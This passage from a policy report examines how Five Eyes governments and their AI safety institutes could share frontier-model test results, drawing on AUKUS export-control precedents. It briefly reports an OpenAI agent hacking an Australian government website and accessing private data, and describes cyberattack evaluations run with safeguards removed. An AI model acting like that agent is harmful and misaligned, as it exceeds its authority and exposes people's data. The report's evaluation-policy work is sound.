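Britain's agreements with the other partners have avoided this kind of dispute, mainly because they promise less. Narayan signed the memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026, with Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister. Besides the work on evaluation practice and research findings, the two institutes agreed to share information on what frontier models can do. The UK government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says the memorandum would also "open the door to staff exchanges", but does not mention access to models or security clearances.

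Australia soon had a direct interest in such evidence. Narayan told reporters in October that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data, although the government knew of no access to personal medical records. Australian officials presumably had the website's records of the attack, but OpenAI held the evidence about why its agent had behaved that way. If UK AISI had tested the same model, it could have shared its general findings under the memorandum, but not what OpenAI had told it in confidence.

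The partnership with Canada is newer and slightly more specific. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, the two governments renewed an agreement they first announced in May 2024. They promised to cooperate on security standards, to hold regular exchanges on capabilities and testing methods, and to explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". They also promised to share information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

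The announcement does not define "sensitive reporting" or specify who may use the channels. The phrase could refer to intelligence about hostile states that use AI, which the five countries' agencies could already exchange, but it could also cover the results of model tests. If UK AISI found that a model could write working attack code for a water company's equipment, an existing intelligence channel would be a sensible way to warn Ottawa, because the people at each end would already have clearances and secure computers and would know the rules for handling the message.

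A secure channel would solve only part of the problem, though, because the rules on developer and originator consent would still apply. The message might also stop at Canada's signals intelligence agency if nobody at the Canadian AI Safety Institute had the necessary clearance or admission. The announcement does not mention clearances, so it is unclear whether the two governments have considered this.

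Neither agreement includes New Zealand, and neither gives Canada or Australia a way to obtain an unreleased American model. Both are mostly promises to explore or share, and no public report yet describes a staff exchange or coordinated test resulting from either.

### CAISI without a leader

In May 2026 CAISI looked like the obvious American partner for allied institutes. It had renegotiated its agreements with developers, and the Commerce Secretary had made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST. But it had already lost one director, whom the government hired in April and fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been its acting director since then, according to ABC News.

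Other staff have also left. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July was therefore probably one of the last results the centre released before it stopped publishing.

The centre's staff now report informally to the White House, and critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true for an ally. A centre with the president's attention might get a British request answered quickly, but a British evaluator would have more reason to wonder whether officials had edited the reply.

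The halt in publication affects the smaller partners first. Anyone in Wellington or Ottawa could read a public CAISI report without a clearance or anyone's permission. An unpublished finding reaches them only if an American official decides to send it, and the official may first need to remove a developer's confidential details. CAISI may still be sharing results privately with UK AISI and others, but there is no public evidence either way.

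UK AISI also loses a way to check its work. When two teams publish a joint result, each has had a chance to catch the other's mistakes, and outsiders can see that they agreed. Without regular joint reports, a disagreement between the UK and the US about how dangerous a model is could stay hidden, or come out only when one government restricts the model and the other does not understand why.

It has also become harder for allies to know whom to ask. CAISI holds the testing agreements, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly made the September request. Britain got an answer by sending a Cabinet minister, with help from its Prime Minister and the King. An official at the Canadian or Australian institute seeking one test result has fewer people to call on for help.

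For now those institutes will probably rely more on UK AISI, which still publishes regularly. It is a capable partner, but it learns about the best American models from the same companies and depends on the same government's goodwill. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK in September, Canada and Australia could not get British test results for it either.

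## What arrangements would let allies share the same evidence?

Arms export rules offer the best precedent for sharing sensitive AI evidence. Since September 2024, approved organisations in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been able to exchange most American defence technology without a separate US licence for each transfer.

They can do this because of AUKUS, a defence pact the three countries announced in September 2021. One part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and the other covers joint work on advanced military technology. Commercial AI models fall outside the arms export rules, so the exemption would not have helped anyone get access to Fable 5 in June 2026. But the exemption is a good guide to what the United States asks of its allies before it stops checking every transfer.

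### The AUKUS exemption

As a first step, Congress required the president to certify that Australia's and Britain's export controls were comparable to American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries met this requirement. Australia had passed a new defence trade law that year, and Britain issued a general licence for trade with its two partners, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project* explains.

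The exemption is section 126.7 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The final text, in the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), lets three groups use it:

- American companies and individuals who have registered with the State Department
- national government departments and agencies in the three countries
- British and Australian organisations on a list of Authorised Users

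To join the list, an organisation signs compliance terms and its own government vets it. The US government then runs its own checks, according to Airforce Technology. UK AISI is part of a government department, so it presumably qualifies without joining. If an American contractor built a model specifically for a weapon, the institute could probably receive it without a licence.

The exemption covers only transfers within the three countries, and not items on the Excluded Technology List. The list includes missile technology, technical data on nuclear weapons and some classified equipment for intelligence gathering and for attacking satellites. The State Department examined three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and estimated that about 18% involved excluded items. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is fast for arms exports but would take up more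 than half of a 30-day testing window.

The exemption can also exclude expertise. An American company cannot use it to give Australia classified advice about excluded intelligence equipment, even if no American hardware or data is transferred. Under a similar rule for AI, an American evaluator might need permission to coach an Australian team through a classified attack method, even if she gave them no documents.

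Membership has grown quickly. In about May 2025, British ministers reported 98 approved British organisations and another 171 going through approval. Australia had 344, largely because it was moving members across from an older treaty scheme. By the end of 2025, the State Department counted more than 700 Authorised Users in the two countries.

These figures count organisations, and neither government seems to have published the number of transfers. Many companies still seem to apply for licences out of habit. The Defence Committee's *AUKUS* (2026), a report by British MPs, called for more British companies, especially smaller ones, to use the reforms. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) describes a February exchange of letters in which senior Australian and American officials encouraged companies to use the exemptions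 "rather than defaulting to licence applications".

AUKUS has made less progress on clearances. The exemption allows classified transfers, but each country's ordinary secrecy rules still apply. The AUKUS rule on employees with a second nationality covers classified items and accepts a clearance from any of the three governments, but its purpose is narrow.

It does little for people who move between the three countries. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the Defence Committee that an expert who leaves to support a partner can lose her clearance and have to reapply when she returns. In April 2026 the committee gave the British government six months to produce a plan for mutual recognition or continuity of clearances. Asked about progress in June, Dan Jarvis reported none and referred to the committee's recommendation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The government's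 formal reply followed in July and may have gone further.

The State Department declined to add Canada to the AUKUS exemption because Congress had provided only for Australia and Britain. Canada has an older exemption for certain unclassified items, which the United States narrowed in 1999 after unauthorised exports and expanded in 2001 after Canada tightened its controls. New Zealand has neither exemption, so a copy of the AUKUS arrangement would exclude two of the Five Eyes.

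### Five ways to share model evidence

Governments could adapt parts of this system to AI evaluation in at least five ways. None of them supplies all four permissions.

| Arrangement | Recognised clearance | Release decision | Developer's consent | Export authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing release decision | Relies on existing agreements | Supplies it for listed kinds of result | Still required for the developer's details | Still required for controlled material |
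| Reports written for release | Unnecessary for an unclassified version | Supplies it for the shorter version | Often unnecessary, if authors leave out the developer's details | Usually unnecessary, if authors leave out controlled details |
| Allied staff posted to the host | Supplies it for the length of the posting | Still limits what she sees | Supplies it only if the developer's agreement covers her | Still required for controlled material |
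| Shared tests, separate access | Necessary only for classified tests | Necessary only for classified tests | Each institute must obtain its own | Still required if the model is under control |
| Advance export authorisation | Does not supply it | Does not supply it | Does not supply it | Supplies it |

### A standing release decision

American disclosure officials could approve certain results in advance for release to named institutes in the other four countries, such as SECRET reports on how well models break into networks. An evaluator at CAISSI or the NSA would then mark a qualifying report for those countries and send it without asking for approval each time.

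The National Disclosure Policy already works roughly like this for military information. The AUKUS list goes further and names organisations. Naming them would help in Britain, where a report that reaches GCHQ does not necessarily reach UK AISI.

An intelligence agency would object to approving reports before knowing what is in them, since a routine cyber test might uncover a software flaw that the NSA wants to keep using. The decision could therefore exclude such material, just as the AUKUS list excludes missile technology, and send those reports to a disclosure officer. If the excluded share were close to the 18% in the State Department's sample, most reports would still go out at once. The share could be higher, because AI results might well be more sensitive than the average arms export.

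### Reports written for release

Whoever writes a classified report could write a less sensitive version at the same time, instead of waiting for an ally to ask. Intelligence agencies have long used this approach, called the tearline method. The five countries have also produced joint public advice on AI. In June 2026, their cyber security partnership called on organisations to act on the risk from AI-assisted attacks, according to the Cabinet Office.

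A shortened report may leave out the details another evaluator needs to check the result. The statement "The model can attack power stations" is alarming, but it gives an evaluator little to verify. The author can avoid this by describing how the test worked and leaving out the attack itself.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed the attack in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A Canadian official could learn a good deal from these details without seeing any attack code.

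A standard form would make it easier for allies to share evidence. It could record the number of attempts and successes, the time allowed, the state of the safeguards, the amount of human help and the reason for any missing section. Readers could then tell whether a test was never run or they are not allowed to see it.

### Allied staff posted to the host institute

CAISI and UK AISI could exchange evaluators for year-long postings. The host would accept one security assurance for the whole posting, so the evaluator would not need a new visit request for every model. Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada both mention staff exchanges, and defence ministries have exchanged officers for decades.

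OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside evaluators are a useful precedent for obtaining the developer's consent. The company promised "deep access", which can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Researchers from Goodfire, one of the four, will work at OpenAI during training runs. A company that accepts outsiders on those terms could presumably accept a visiting British official inside a government team.

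The host might still have to keep her out of some meetings, because a posting does not make NOFORN material releasable. Frequent exclusions would weaken the case for joint testing. The two governments could reduce this problem by deciding what can be released before choosing the work, and by assigning her to models and tests that she can follow from start to finish. They would also need to keep her British clearance active while she is away, or she could return to the problem that Mott MacDonald described.

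### Shared tests, separate access

Each government could get its own access to a model and run the same tests. The institutes would share questions, software and scoring methods without having to share a developer's secrets. Britain has promised this kind of cooperation with Australia and Canada, and the two larger institutes had already used it for Kimi K3.

Sharing tests would also save money. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its simulated company, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. If five governments each built such a test, they would waste scarce experts' time on nearly identical work. But a test shared among five governments is more likely to leak, and a developer could then train a model on the answers, perhaps by accident. To reduce that risk, the institutes could share the software that runs a test but change the network or the questions.

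The arrangement fails if an institute can't get the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to work with UK AISI, which has skilled staff and a record of finding weaknesses. A new institute in Wellington would have less to offer them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes a shared governance framework for outside evaluators, and the full paper, *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), includes an "Access–Risk Matrix". Such common standards could help a small institute show that it can protect a model, though the developer could still refuse. Until it gets access, the institute could practise on open-weight models.

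### Advance export authorisation

The Commerce Department could authorise named allied institutes before it next restricts a model, so that an order like the one in June would leave their access in place. The authorisation should cover institutes rather than listed individuals, so that new employees don't need new licences. The June annex worked in a similar way when it restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and their foreign staff.

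Allies began asking for something like this within days of the order. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia should press for access on behalf of trusted American allies. Both proposals go well beyond evaluators, who would be easier to exempt because there are so few of them.

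Commerce officials could reply that they issue emergency orders because they do not yet know how dangerous a model is, and that an exemption written months earlier would limit them when they most need freedom to act. But asking an allied institute may be the quickest way to find out. The authorisation could also let Commerce suspend an institute for a stated reason, such as a breach of its network.

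The harder problem is that the Commerce Secretary could withdraw the authorisation whenever he wanted if it existed only in a letter from him. The AUKUS exemption is more secure because Congress wrote it into law and the governments signed agreements to support it.

### Should the United States review models first?

All five arrangements would work less well if Washington insisted on finishing its own review before allies could begin theirs. The September dispute was about that order of access, and there are some good arguments for the American position.

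The main argument against giving allies access is that the United States needs to secure its own systems before anyone else receives a model that could attack them. A second is that each additional reviewer creates more sensitive records, including notes on how to defeat the model's safeguards, which someone could steal. This risk exists even if the reviewer never holds a copy of the model, since evaluators usually access it through the developer.

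These arguments support a short delay, but they are weaker for models about to go on sale. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the September request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. If the request did cover those models, it kept them from British government testers at about the time ordinary customers got them.

One argument against US-first review is the size of CAISI, which the Associated Press called "tiny". A mistake by such a small team could easily go unnoticed until release. UK AISI has published that its hardest test was beaten sooner than it expected. Outsiders would learn much less if the only result came from a classified American benchmark.

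Allies would also depend on the consent of one government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain should plan now for losing access. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web. That may be too pessimistic, since Britain recovered at least some access within weeks. But it did so through ministers, not through a right it could invoke next time.

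Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that different countries could receive different versions of the same American model. An allied institute might then test the foreign version thoroughly and still know little about the version that Americans use or that a thief could steal from an American company.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a much bigger change, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Allied governments would presumably have a stronger claim to see the evidence if they had helped to build the model. But a project on that scale would take years to negotiate, and the institutes need to test models now.

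A fixed head start would be a better compromise. The US government could have a model to itself for a week or ten days, after which allied institutes would get access automatically unless an American official gave a specific reason to refuse. This conflicts with an idea from Theo Bearman, one of the think tank staff whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected. He wants longer testing periods before release because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He is probably right that they need more time, but if only the US government got the extra days, allies would wait longer, so they should be able to test during the same period.

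### The three evaluators without a visit

Writing reports for release is the most promising of the five arrangements. It needs no new law or treaty, can start with a single test, and helps people with lower clearances. In the invented Virginia test, it could make a big difference to Ruth (British, with SC), Owen (British, with DV) and Meera (Indian, with SC). Their visit would have come about two weeks too late.

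This time the Americans run the test without visitors from 8 to 12 March 2027, within the developer's 30 days. They know that Britain wants the results, so they plan the documents in advance. By the following Wednesday they have an unclassified summary that the developer has approved, a SECRET report for all the Five Eyes and a TOP SECRET annex for Britain. The intelligence agency reduces its codeword briefing to one paragraph in the SECRET report. The Americans send everything to UK AISI through secure government channels.

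Ruth reads the SECRET report in London, where her Security Check (SC) clearance is enough, and also gets the paragraph from the codeword briefing. Owen can read the annex, which Ruth can't, but he still doesn't have the full briefing. Neither has had to ask the embassy for a visit.

Meera probably can't read the SECRET report, because the United States has released it to five countries and she isn't a citizen of any of them. But she can read the summary, which gives the number of attempts, the successes and the state of the safeguards. If the developer has also given UK AISI access to the model, and no export order prevents it, she can help design a British test and run it before the 30 days end. All three can then compare their own result with the American one.

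Because she stays at home, Ruth can't watch the model work or notice that a tester has accidentally given it a hint, and a secure call with the American team would only partly make up for that. The arrangement also makes more work for the Americans, who have to write three documents in a few days, mostly for readers in other countries. Unless their managers treat this as part of the job, they may well write one report and mark it NOFORN.
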